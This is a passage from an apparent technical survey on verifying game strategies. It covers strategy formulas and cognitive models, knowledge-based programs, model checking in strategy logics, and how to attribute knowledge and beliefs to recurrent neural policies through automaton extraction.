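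Ghosh and Verbrugge also made a prediction about response times in two new games, 1″ and 3″. In game 1″, P's payoffs are the same as in the example game, and in game 3″, h gives P 4 instead of 3. They expected participants whose choices fit both the own-payoff rule and the short-sighted rule to be slower in game 1″ than in game 3″, which would show that these participants were using the own-payoff rule. But no choice can fit both rules, because in both games the own-payoff rule prescribes d and the short-sighted rule prescribes c. The second experiment with people used these two games, but its main results concern choices and explanations, and there seems to be no published test of the predicted difference in times.

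### Generating players automatically

Writing a simulated player by hand is slow work. *Automatically translating logical strategy formulas into cognitive models* (2018) presented a program that takes a formula and a game and produces a PRIMs model, as a proof of concept. Top and colleagues describe the system in full. To make it work, they had to settle several things that the logic leaves open:

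- A comparison such as (1 ≤ 2) does not indicate which payoffs it compares, so they labelled every payoff.
- The parts of a precondition have no order in logic, but a model has to check them one after another. The translator arranges them along the shortest path through the tree, because the eye-tracking data suggest that people look that way.
- A formula allows any move where its precondition is false, but a simulated player has to make a particular one. The model tries any other formulas on its list and, if none applies, chooses at random.
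- The translator does not handle negation. In games with two moves at each node, "not e" can become "f".

They also had to decide how a model checks a belief. The model has a set of strategies in memory, such as those that backward induction gives for the game. To check whether C will play e after b and d, it searches for a strategy of C that begins with b. The belief holds if the model retrieves be, but not if it retrieves bf or nothing.

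Top and colleagues ran the generated players in four games like those of the second experiment, always starting from n2 after C had played b. They simulated 48 virtual participants for each model, and each participant played 48 games.

| Simulated player | Games 1 and 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction, written by hand | always c | c about half the time | c about half the time |
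| Backward induction, generated | c about half the time | d more often than c | c about half the time |
| Forward induction, generated | c about half the time | almost always d | c about half the time |

In games 1 and 2, the generated players do not follow the strategies they are named after. Both solution methods predict that C will play a at the start, so the models have no strategy for C in memory that begins with b. Once C plays b, they cannot confirm any belief about C's next move and choose at random. A similar problem arises in the logic, where a P who was certain of a and has no plan for revising that belief would then believe everything. The model written by hand avoids the problem because it calculates from the end of the tree and needs no expectations from memory.

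A model with one formula plays the prescribed move with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2, where q is the probability that it confirms the formula's precondition. One model represents a cautious P, who plays c in game 4 if P believes that C will play e. Of the strategies in its memory that begin with b, two are be and three are bf, so q is 2/5 and the predicted share of c is 0.7. The simulated share was very close to this. In games 1 and 2, q is 0, so the probability of the prescribed move is one half.

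So a generated player's choices depend heavily on what the researchers put into its memory. If the cautious player's memory contained be three times and bf twice, the same formula would yield c 80% of the time. A match with human choices would therefore support the combination of formula and memory contents, and researchers could get a similar match from another formula by changing the contents.

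The arithmetic is wrong for some players with two formulas. When a model checks the first formula and fails, it may already have retrieved the strategy that confirms the second. That retrieval raises the strategy's activation, which makes the second check more likely to succeed. Earlier games affect later ones in the same way, so a virtual participant who starts with c tends to keep playing c. As a result, one participant's 48 games are far from independent observations.

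The own-payoff player took a little under twice as long to respond as the short-sighted one, both in the models Top and colleagues wrote by hand and in those they generated. Players with formulas for first-order or second-order theory of mind were much slower than players with formulas for zero-order reasoning. Ghosh and Verbrugge found a similar order among participants in the first experiment. Those who later gave second-order answers had taken longest over their first decisions, followed by those who gave first-order and then zero-order answers. The agreement is encouraging, but only five participants gave zero-order answers, and many other theories would also predict that thinking about more things takes longer.

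### The formula as a recipe

The translation depends on how a formula is written as well as on what it means. In game 1′, the short-sighted rule κ and the bare instruction [root ↦ c] denote the same set of strategies, cg and ch, because the payoffs and the comparison in κ are true there. But a player built from κ looks up two endings and compares them before acting, while one built from the bare instruction only has to check that it is at the root.

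The model's response time for the own-payoff rule can depend on how the rule is worded. Three comparisons are enough to find the highest of four payoffs, but the formula that Top and colleagues gave their translator lists all six pairs. Deleting the three extra comparisons, which are true, would not change the set of strategies, but the model would make three fewer retrievals from memory and respond faster. One wording could therefore match human times better than another with the same meaning.

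This helps in finding out how a person reasons, since two people with the same strategy may go through different steps. But it also means that a model's response time depends on the formula's wording, the order in which the translator arranges the parts, and the architecture's assumptions about memory. The generated models were too slow, but their formulas may still be right and the simulated eye movements wrong.

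The belief operator also changes meaning in translation. A simulated P that retrieves *be* from memory expects *e* even if C is about to play *f*. The 2018 semantics cannot represent this error. Being able to make it makes the simulated player more like a person, but it also means that the player's behaviour cannot show whether P satisfies η¹ under the published definition.

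## Programs that test knowledge, and tools that verify strategies

In the strategy formulas and the simulated players, a modeller supplies P's belief about C. Computer scientists who study distributed systems have written rules of the same form, "if you know this, do that", but they compute the agent's knowledge from the system's behaviour, including what the rule itself makes the agent do.

### Knowledge-based programs

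In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) call such a rule a knowledge-based program. Each line has the form "if t and k, do a", where t is a test of the agent's local state (all the information it holds at that moment) and k is a test of what the agent knows. In one of their examples, a sender keeps transmitting a bit until the sender knows that the receiver has it. The rule doesn't mention acknowledgements, so it suits different channels. If the channel can lose messages, the sender has to repeat the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. If every message arrives in the round it was sent, the sender stops after one message because it then knows that the receiver has the bit.

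An agent cannot directly run a program that tests its knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true at every point, in every possible run of the system, where the agent has its current local state. Its knowledge therefore depends on which runs are possible, but those depend on its actions, which in turn depend on its knowledge. Fagin and colleagues handle this circularity by treating the program as a specification. An ordinary program, which tests only the local state, implements the specification if both prescribe the same actions in every situation that arises when the ordinary program runs.

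Some specifications have several implementations and some have none. Suppose an agent holds a bit that starts at 0 and sees nothing except the value of the bit. Here are two programs for this agent:

- Program A: if you know that the bit will become 1, set it to 1; otherwise do nothing.
- Program B: if you know that the bit will become 1, do nothing; otherwise set it to 1.

The agent has no clock, so until the bit changes it cannot tell rounds apart and must act the same way in each. It therefore either sets the bit in the first round or never sets it. Each behaviour produces a single run, and the agent knows whatever is true in that run.

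| What the agent does while the bit is 0 | Does it know that the bit will become 1? | Program A requires | Program B requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 1 | Yes | Set it to 1 | Do nothing |
| Nothing | No | Do nothing | Set it to 1 |

Both behaviours match what program A requires, so A has two implementations. B has none, because neither behaviour matches what it requires. Program A comes from Fagin and colleagues. Their example of a program without an implementation sets the bit if and only if the agent knows that the bit will never be 1, and the same argument shows that it has no implementation.

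Fagin and colleagues admit that these programs are contrived, but also describe a more natural case. A robot moves along a track from position 0, one step at a time, at moments it does not control. Its sensor shows its position with an error of at most 1, and the robot has no information except the current reading. The robot should halt as soon as it knows that it is at position 2, 3 or 4. The programs "halt at a reading of 3" and "halt at a reading of 3, 4 or 5" both implement this rule.

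A reading of 3 always means position 2, 3 or 4, so the robot knows enough to halt. A reading of 4 might mean position 5 under the first program, because the robot can pass position 4 without ever getting a reading of 3. Under the second program, every possible reading at position 4 makes the robot halt, so it never gets to 5, and a reading of 4 can only mean position 3 or 4. With the same sensor and the same reading, the robot knows that it is in the right region only under the second program.

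*Knowledge-based programs* (1997), a later paper by the same four authors, gives a condition under which a program corresponds to exactly one system. For example, if the tests concern only what has happened so far and the agents always know the time, the actions up to one round determine what the agents know in the next, so we can work out the whole system round by round. The bit programs don't meet the first requirement because they test the future, and the robot doesn't meet the second because it has no clock. According to *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (2023), another approach gives every program some meaning but no longer distinguishes contradictory programs from sensible ones.

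*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) presents a practical way to find an implementation. The designer guesses an ordinary test for each knowledge test. A model checker, which computes whether a formula is true in a model, then determines whether the two tests agree in the resulting system. If they do not, the designer revises the guess and runs the check again.

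### Why strategy formulas avoid the circle

A strategy formula involves no such circle, because the modeller fixes the valuation and the belief relation before testing any strategy. The drawback is that the model may contradict the strategy under test. The following comparison is an inference from the published clauses. Consider a formula that resembles program B:

[at2 ∧ B(P,n2)c ↦ d] · [at2 ∧ ¬B(P,n2)c ↦ c]

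The formula requires P to play d at n2 if P believes that P will play c there, and to play c otherwise. Suppose P treats only n2 as possible at n2. The formula then leaves the strategies dg and dh if the valuation lists c at n2, and cg and ch if it does not. Either way, the remaining strategies make the opposite move at n2 from the one the valuation records for P. If we also required the valuation to agree with the strategy, no strategy would satisfy the formula, just as no program implements B.

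The formula η¹ has a milder version of this problem. In a model that lists g at n4, it can still leave dh as a possible strategy, even though P would play h there if P followed dh.

### Programs that test degrees of belief

Knowledge tests assume that the agent is never wrong. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs that test the agent's degrees of belief, which can be mistaken. In the paper's example, a robot searches for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2 and the robot is at 0, but the robot believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. It senses until it is confident enough of its position, then tries to move one unit east, and repeats this until it is certain that it is at 2. Each attempt to move succeeds half the time, and the robot cannot observe whether it moved.

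The robot's model of the world can differ from the real one. Its sensor signals coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 elsewhere, but the robot believes that the sensor is always right. Suppose it moves once and then senses. After the move, it assigns probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to positions 0, 1 and 2, so a signal makes it certain that it is at 2. In fact it can only be at 0 or 1, and it gets a false signal with probability 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

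Liu and Lakemeyer want to verify, among other properties, that the robot has a probability of at least 0.05 of being certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. In the sequence just described, false signals alone are enough to reach this threshold. The basic statements of their property language concern only the robot's beliefs, so verifying the property does not establish that the robot is near the coffee.

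Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a belief program has a given property, even if the effects of actions do not depend on the state of the world. They show that such an algorithm could also decide whether some input leads a probabilistic automaton to an accepting state with at least a given probability, which no algorithm can do in general. They also identify a special case that an algorithm can decide.

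### Short lists of conditions and actions

Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano restricted the rules instead, so that people could follow them and computers could search through them. They defined a natural strategy as an ordered list of pairs, each with a condition and an action. The agent performs the action paired with the first condition that is true. The last condition is always true, so the agent always has an action to perform. The strategy's complexity is the total size of its conditions, which may not exceed a bound k.

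We can write P's strategies this way if we rename c and g as "left" and d and h as "right", so that P has the same two actions at both nodes. The strategy dg becomes the list (at2, right), (⊤, left), where ⊤ is always true. The strategy cg is the single pair (⊤, left). If at2 and ⊤ each count as one symbol, dg has complexity 2 and cg has complexity 1.

A list of this kind fixes one action in every state, so it can represent cg alone, which no strategy formula can do. Top and colleagues gave their simulated players a similar order. But the conditions in natural strategies describe only the current state or, in a richer version, the history of states, and do not mention beliefs. A list can therefore record what P does at n2, but not that P does it because of an expectation about C.

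### Three questions for an automated check

Verifying a strategy can mean checking whether it conforms to a formula, whether it achieves a goal whatever the other players do, or whether any strategy achieves that goal. These checks can give different answers, for example when the game starts at n2, the formula is [at2 ↦ d], and the goal is for P to get at least 2.

| P's strategy | Conforms to [at2 ↦ d]? | Guarantees P at least 2? |
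|---|---|---|
| c | No | Yes |
| d then g | Yes | No, because C can play e |
| d then h | Yes | No, because C can play e |

Some strategy achieves the goal, but the formula does not allow it. We can answer the conformity question by hand on a single tree, as shown earlier. Most automated tools address the other two questions.

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, expresses the question of whether any strategy achieves a goal. Let "two" be an atom that is true at the leaves where P gets at least 2. The formula

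⟨⟨P⟩⟩F two

is true at a state if P has a strategy such that every play that fits it reaches such a leaf. F stands for "at some point". The formula is true at n2, where P can play c, and false at n1, where C can end the game with a and leave P with 1. An extension, ATL∗, allows more complicated goals, such as "from some point on, this server stays safe".

ATL formulas name players but not strategies. Strategy logic has variables for strategies, so one formula can refer to the same strategy twice. With "four" for the leaves where P gets at least 4, an example is

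∃x (∃y (P,x)(C,y)F four ∧ ∀z (P,x)(C,z)F two).

The notation (P,x) means that P follows strategy x. The formula requires a single strategy for P that yields 4 against some strategy of C and never yields less than 2. It is false at n2, because c never yields 4 and "d then g" yields 1 if C plays e. The corresponding ATL formula, ⟨⟨C,P⟩⟩F four ∧ ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F two, is true at n2 because P can use a different strategy for each part.

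A version of strategy logic can also express conformity. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, introduce a logic in which a formula can assign strategies to some players and leave the others free. Take the formula

(P,x) A G(at2 → X after_d),

where A means "in every play that fits the assigned strategies", G means "at every point", X means "at the next point", and after_d is an atom that is true only at n3. A strategy x satisfies this formula exactly if it conforms to [at2 ↦ d]. It even treats unreachable nodes in the same way, because A covers only plays that fit x.

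None of these formulas compares one strategy with another, which a player needs to do to find the best one. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) adds such comparisons. One of its formulas requires a strategy that reaches a target with at least as high a probability as any other strategy of the same player, whatever the opponent does. From n2, c meets this standard for the target "two" and "d then g" meets it for the target "four", but no strategy meets it for both. Checking formulas of this logic is undecidable in general, but an algorithm exists if the strategies have bounded memory.

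### Strategies that use only what the player can see

In the example game, P always knows which node play has reached. But a player who cannot tell two states apart cannot carry out a strategy that requires a different move in each. Suppose P is at m1 or m2, cannot tell which, and can go left or right at both. Going left wins at m1, and going right wins at m2.

| Move at m1 | Move at m2 | Can P carry it out? | Where it wins |
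|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | m1 only |
| Left | Right | No | Both |
| Right | Left | No | Neither |
| Right | Right | Yes | m2 only |

There are four strategies, but only two are uniform, meaning that they make the same move in all states the player cannot tell apart. A tool that allowed all four would report that P can win from both nodes, although P would need information it doesn't have to do so. He and colleagues therefore consider only uniform strategies. They also assume that indistinguishable states offer the same moves, since a player could otherwise tell the states apart by their available moves.

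Adding a knowledge operator K to strategy logic brings out a further difference:

- K_P ∃x (P,x) A X win: P knows that P has a winning strategy.
- ∃x (P,x) K_P A X win: P has a strategy that P knows to be winning.

The first formula is true at m1 and at m2, because each node has a uniform strategy that wins from there. The second is false at both, because no uniform strategy wins from both nodes. P knows that a winning strategy exists but not which one it is. ATL has a corresponding objective reading, in which a strategy has to succeed from the actual state, and a subjective reading, in which the same strategy has to succeed from every state that members of the coalition consider possible. A tester who wants to know whether P can win on purpose needs the subjective reading.

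### Knowing another player's strategy

The formula η¹ concerns P's view of C's strategy. An operator for knowledge of states does not automatically cover this. The clause that He and colleagues use keeps the assigned strategies fixed when evaluation moves from the actual state to another state that P considers possible, so in effect P knows every strategy that the formula has assigned. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, observe that most work assumes agents know either everyone's strategy or nobody else's. They propose a model that can represent cases in between.

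The model includes a set of sequences of agents. If the sequence PC is in the set, P knows C's strategy. If CPC is in it, C knows that P knows C's strategy, and so on. Two assignments of strategies look the same to P if they agree on P's own strategy and on the strategies P knows.

They illustrate the effect with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In a game between Ann, Ben and Cara, Ben has a 1 and Cara has a 2, which she can play only after the 1. Ann can give one hint. If she tells Ben about his 1, he plays it. If she tells Cara about her 2 instead, Ben and Cara may both play their cards, provided Ben works out that he has the 1.

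Ben can do this if he knows Ann's strategy, which is to give Cara the hint if Ben has a 1 and otherwise to tell Ben that he has no 1s. If he does not know her strategy, he learns nothing about his own cards from the hint to Cara. Ann can rely on the better hint only if she knows that Ben knows her strategy. Ben draws a conclusion from a past move, as a player does in forward induction, but he does not have to infer Ann's strategy because he already knows it.

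In another example, two agents have the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. One agent picks the smaller or the larger value without announcing the result. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if that agent's strategy is common knowledge. They also show that an algorithm can check any formula of their language without common knowledge. A formula with n nested knowledge operators depends only on sequences of up to n + 2 agents, so the algorithm has finitely many cases to check. It is an open question whether an algorithm exists for formulas with common knowledge.

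This model has the same limitation for η¹ as the 2018 belief language, because it has no state in which P expects f while C is about to play e. P either knows C's strategy, and so is right about C's next move, or considers every strategy of C possible. P can still be wrong about who knows what.

### How hard the checks are

The difficulty depends on the logic, on what the players can see and remember, and on how the user describes the system. A user can list every state or write a compact description in terms of variables. With 30 yes-or-no variables, a short description can cover more than a billion states. He and colleagues compare the two forms of input for players without memory:

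| Logic | Players see | List of states | Compact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Everything | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| ATL | Part of the state | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL∗ | Part of the state | Polynomial space | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | Part of the state | Polynomial space | AEXP(poly) |

The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. Such a solver could find a suitable uniform strategy, if one exists, without trying them all. P^NEXP is similar, but the solver must handle exponentially longer guesses. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a limited number of switches between "there is" and "for all". The two entries for P^NEXP correct an earlier result by Huang, Chen and Su, which placed both problems in the lower class NEXP.

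Checking is harder when players remember the whole history. If they also see the whole state, checking ATL∗ takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time for full strategy logic. If they see only part of the state, checking ATL∗ is undecidable.

The combination is hard because past observations can help a player tell apart two states that look the same now. A strategy may therefore need to depend on arbitrarily long histories, and no general method can search through all such strategies. This problem does not arise in the example game, which ends after at most four moves and so has finitely many histories.

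Natural strategies avoid the problem by limiting the size of the rule to a bound k. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking natural strategies without memory takes polynomial time if k is fixed. However, the number of candidate strategies can grow exponentially with k, so this helps little in practice unless k is small.

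### What current tools can handle

*ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for checking ATL∗ in systems where players see everything. The tool can list states one by one or represent large sets of them symbolically, using logical formulas. On a test system made of counters, the version that lists states took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version handled more than 3 million in under 1.5 hours.

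These figures are for plays that end. For infinite plays, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool with the older MCMAS-SL[1G], which covers a more expressive logic. The task was to check that each of several processes competing for a resource can make sure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL∗AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
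| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

With six processes, the older tool took almost 17 hours, and the new one was about 2,800 times faster. But the largest system in this test has only 257 states, so the figure of 3 million does not apply to every kind of property. The size of the formula matters too. In another test with finite plays and only about 1,000 states, the tool failed when the formula described 19 or more events in sequence, because the programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

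The tool has also been used to analyse a model of a computer network in which two defenders protect five servers against an attacker. In this model, the defenders need a budget of 10 to 14 units to guarantee safety, depending on how they judge suspicious events. Real defenders would see only part of what the attacker does. Verification is undecidable in that case for players with perfect recall, so Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli approximated it by restricting which actions the defenders may take at each level of suspicion. This prevents the defenders from reacting to some events they could not have noticed, but it is not the same as requiring uniform strategies.

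Aruta and colleagues use a language model to propose natural strategies, and a model checker tests each one. If a proposal fails, the language model can get an explanation and try again. They built a collection of 4,211 problems and report 92% accuracy on a set of 1,411. The errors were 41 proposals that the checker rejected and 72 cases in which the language model proposed nothing although a winning strategy might exist.

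Some of the 72 cases may be correct refusals. Aruta and colleagues checked whether a winning strategy might exist using ordinary ATL, which ignores the bound on complexity. If winning strategies exist but all exceed the bound, the language model is right to propose nothing, but its answer is still counted as an error. The successes are more reliable, because in each one either the checker certified a strategy or ATL ruled out any winning strategy.

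The new method took about 200 seconds for 50 states, 11 cooperating agents and a bound of 100, while an older tool that searches all strategies ran out of time at 14 states. However, the new method mostly checks whether a particular strategy wins, which is much easier than the older tool's task of determining whether any strategy within the bound wins. A proposed strategy that passes the check shows that a winning strategy exists, but if every proposed strategy fails, there may still be one that wins.

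### What a positive verdict guarantees

If the tool works correctly, a positive verdict means that the formula is true in the model. For a formula such as ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F two, the verdict covers everything the opponent could do in the model, including behaviour nobody has observed, so it establishes more than any number of observed plays could.

But this formula is true whenever a suitable strategy exists. It is true at n2 because P could play c, even if P actually plays d and ends up with 1. To learn about a particular agent, a tester has to check the strategy the agent follows. If the agent is a hand-written program, the tester may be able to derive its strategy from the code. For a person or a trained network, the strategy is a hypothesis based on observed behaviour, unless someone can verify the network itself.

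The verdict also depends on the payoffs, available moves and information that the model gives each player. If P can tell m1 from m2 in the model but not in reality, the tool may certify a strategy that P cannot carry out. With knowledge tests, an error about one part of the system can affect the rest. The robot that halts at a reading of 4 knows where it is only because it would have halted earlier at position 4. If it fails to halt there even once, a later reading of 4 no longer means what it does in the model.

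Checking η¹ would also require knowing what the agent believes at n2. The tools compute knowledge from a user-supplied relation between states. For a deployed agent, someone must first work out which internal states correspond to being at n2 and which to expecting f.

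## Assigning beliefs to a learned agent: the formal problem

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that maps inputs to actions. The numbers in it have no labels such as "n2" or "expects f", so the formula η¹ does not apply to the policy until someone connects those numbers to the game tree.

### Hidden states are not nodes

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe a policy with memory as a single function:

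r(o, h) = (a, h′)

The function r takes the agent's current observation o and its hidden state h, a vector from the previous step. It returns an action a and a new hidden state h′, which replaces h at the next step. In a recurrent neural network, training adjusts the parameters of r until the actions earn enough reward or match a set of examples.

Suppose P in the example game is such a network. To evaluate B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e, we need to know which nodes P's belief relation for n2 links to the current one. Training gives us r, which we can run to get a hidden state each time P has to move, but it does not give us the belief relation.

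We cannot assume that hidden states and nodes match one to one, because the same hidden state may occur at several nodes. If the input shows P only that it is P's turn, and the network keeps nothing from earlier steps, h is the same at n2 and n4. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) treats the finite-state machine as the standard example of a machine that forgets, since remembering every message in general takes unlimited memory. One node may also produce several hidden states. The inputs "C has continued" and "C chose not to stop" both describe n2 but give the network different numbers, and random sensor noise also changes the numbers it receives.

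Even a perfect match would identify only the node that P's hidden state stands for. η¹ also depends on what P expects C to do at n3, and the 2018 language cannot represent that expectation when it is false.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

Epistemic logic has a good answer to the mismatch. In interpreted systems, the semantics behind knowledge-based programs, the possibilities are all the situations in which the agent has the same local state, so they don't have to be nodes.

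The local state can take any form. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests as a rule of thumb that it contain the information the agent may use when deciding what to do. For a recurrent policy, that is the hidden state and the current input. Neither kind of mismatch then causes a problem. If n2 and n4 yield the same local state, P does not know which of them play has reached. If n2 yields two local states, the system has two situations in which play is at n2.

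This also answers the objection that the network contains no sentence such as "C has played b". *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment. Knowledge defined this way obeys the usual laws, and the machine doesn't have to store any formulas. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call this notion external because a designer uses it to reason about the machine, but the machine cannot answer questions based on this knowledge. An external notion is enough for a tester who wants to describe an agent from outside.

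The difficulty is that the definition asks for exactly the same local state, and vectors of real numbers seldom coincide. Take a network with one hidden number, which starts at 0, and the update

h′ = h/2 + x, where each input x is 0 or 1.

After any given number of steps, every sequence of inputs leads to a different h, because the inputs are in effect the binary digits of h. The first of ten inputs still changes h by 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. The network therefore "knows" its first input, even if no action depends on a difference that small. A large network that mixes thousands of numbers at each step will usually know nearly everything about its history in this sense.

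Some networks do erase information completely, for example by replacing every negative number with 0. Rounding can also erase it, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the example above, rounding removes an input after about 24 further steps at single precision. Limited precision also makes every network that runs on a computer a finite-state machine. But a hidden state of 15 single-precision numbers has up to 2⁴⁸⁰ possible values, so knowing that the machine is finite doesn't help to work out which differences between its states matter.

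### A toy case with three answers

The natural remedy is to count similar hidden states as the same local state. In this invented example, P's hidden state is a single number, which we treat as the whole local state. At n2 the number is 0.310 with the wording "C has continued" and 0.312 with the wording "C chose not to stop". At n4 it is always 0.740.

| Two hidden states count as the same if they | Resulting groups | What P knows at n2 |
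|---|---|---|
| are exactly equal | 0.310; 0.312; 0.740 | The node and the wording |
| differ by at most 0.01 | 0.310 and 0.312; 0.740 | The node, but not the wording |
| lie on the same side of 0.8 | 0.310, 0.312 and 0.740 | Only what is true at both nodes, such as that C has played b |

One network in one situation thus has three different sets of knowledge, depending on a choice that the tester makes.

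P's moves can rule out some of these choices. Suppose we again call c and g "left" and d and h "right", and P plays d at n2 and g at n4. The cut at 0.8 puts both nodes in one group, but P goes right at n2 and left at n4, so the strategy would not be uniform and the cut is too coarse for this P. These moves don't help us choose between exact equality and the tolerance, and if P played left at both nodes, we couldn't rule out the cut either.

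Using a tolerance also causes problems. Suppose a third and a fourth wording of n2 give 0.318 and 0.326. The value 0.318 is within 0.01 of both 0.310 and 0.326, but those two differ by 0.016. Consider the fact "the input did not use the fourth wording". At 0.310, P knows this fact, because no value within 0.01 belongs to the fourth wording. At 0.318, P does not know it. Since P at 0.310 considers 0.318 possible, P knows the fact without knowing that it knows, which violates the usual laws of knowledge. Merging every chain of close neighbours into one group would restore the laws, but then 42 suitably spaced values between 0.310 and 0.740 would merge n2 with n4.

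The size of the tolerance is also meaningful only relative to the network's scale. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies networks that update the hidden state by multiplying it with an input-dependent matrix and choose the action with the highest score. Multiplying such a network's starting vector by 100 also multiplies all later hidden states and scores by 100, so every action stays the same. In the toy case, the values would become 31.0, 31.2 and 74.0. With a tolerance of 0.01, P would now know the wording, although its behaviour would be unchanged.

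### From knowledge to belief

However we group the hidden states, the result is knowledge, which is always true, while η¹ needs a belief, which can be false.

Knowledge in this sense also depends on P's opponent. If C is a program that always plays bf, then f follows in every run, so P knows at n2 that C will play f. If we replace C with a program that tosses a coin at n3, P no longer knows this, even though P's network is unchanged.

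In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern define belief by adding a measure of plausibility to the states an agent considers possible. The agent believes a claim if it knows that the claim is more plausible than its negation. Under natural conditions, such beliefs can be false but obey the usual laws of belief. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* uses a version in which the plausibility measure depends on the agent's local state and the agent believes everything it knows. A P that knows the exact wording of its input therefore also believes that the input has that wording, so the choice of grouping affects belief as well as knowledge.

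For a learned policy, we still have to supply the plausibility measure, and could derive it from training data. Suppose C played f after b in 90 of 100 training games, and we count more frequent continuations as more plausible. Then P believes at n2 that C will play f, and this belief is false whenever C plays e.

That is the right kind of belief for η¹, but it describes the training games better than it describes the network. Any network with the same training games and grouping would get the same belief, including one that plays c whatever C does. The belief operator also requires players to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, and frequencies break this rule. Two claims can each be true in 60% of games while both are true in only 20%, so P would believe each claim and disbelieve their conjunction. Friedman and Halpern's framework includes measures without this defect, such as a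 ranking of states by how surprising they would be, but training does not produce such a ranking either.

### Grouping hidden states by what the network does

A grouping of hidden states that ignores scale and wording has to be based on behaviour. Two hidden states belong together if the network would act the same way from then on, whatever inputs follow. This is the coarsest grouping that preserves the network's behaviour. If it produces finitely many groups, they form a finite automaton, which is a list of states with a rule that gives the action and next state for each input. A policy without memory can instead be represented by a decision tree, which uses yes-or-no tests of the input to choose an action.

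Nobody can try every future input, so methods for extracting automata use approximations. Das and Mozer assumed that the task needs only a finite set of states and that noise from inaccurate weights blurs them. They built a network that recovers the discrete states by clustering during training. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simpler method, which treats two hidden states as one if the distance between them is below a small number ε, as in the second row of the toy case. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) starts from many separate states and merges them. This method extracted faithful automata from networks for every language in a standard set of simple formal languages, and more data improved the results.

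Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can yield an automaton even when the network does not implement one. In some networks, tiny differences between hidden states grow over time. If the update doubles every difference, the gap of 0.002 between 0.310 and 0.312 becomes 0.512 after eight steps, and the two states may then lead to different actions. An observer who measures hidden states coarsely gets a tidy list of states that does not describe how the network works.

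Recent work deals with this danger by checking the extracted automaton. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on planning problems in which the agent observes only part of the environment, then extracted small controllers in two ways. One method, Alergia, arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if the network's later actions do not differ statistically. The other trains a second network to imitate the first, but restricts its memory to a fixed number of states. A model checker then computed how well each controller performs in the environment.

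| Problem | States of the environment | Network, by simulation | Alergia controller | Fixed-memory controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 memory states) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Higher values are better, and each figure summarizes ten runs. Training took about 23 minutes, and extraction took between two and eight minutes. The losses were larger when one policy had to work in a family of environments. In one such problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, so the limit on memory had caused it.

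The guarantee covers the controller's performance, so a user can deploy the controller in place of the network and rely on the computed value. But the controller can perform as well as the network without making the same moves. In the example game, if C plays f a third of the time, c and "d then g" are both worth 2 to P, so a controller could match a network's value and still make the opposite move at n2.

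Under statistical merging, whether P counts as able to tell two wordings apart can also depend on how many games are observed. Suppose P plays d in 58% of games with one wording and 61% with the other. With 100 games for each wording, the difference is well within chance, so the method merges the two hidden states. With 10,000 games for each, the same percentages differ significantly, and the method keeps the states apart.

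Papazov and colleagues come closest to an exact result. They trained networks on records of a hand-written expert program that moves around a grid, reading and writing symbols. The records contained what the expert read, wrote and did, but not its internal states. In the most ambitious task, the expert was an interpreter that runs other programs stored on the grid. A network with 4,335 parameters and a hidden state of 15 numbers learned this task from 75 records with inputs of at most five symbols. It then handled inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, including when it ran five programs absent from the training data.

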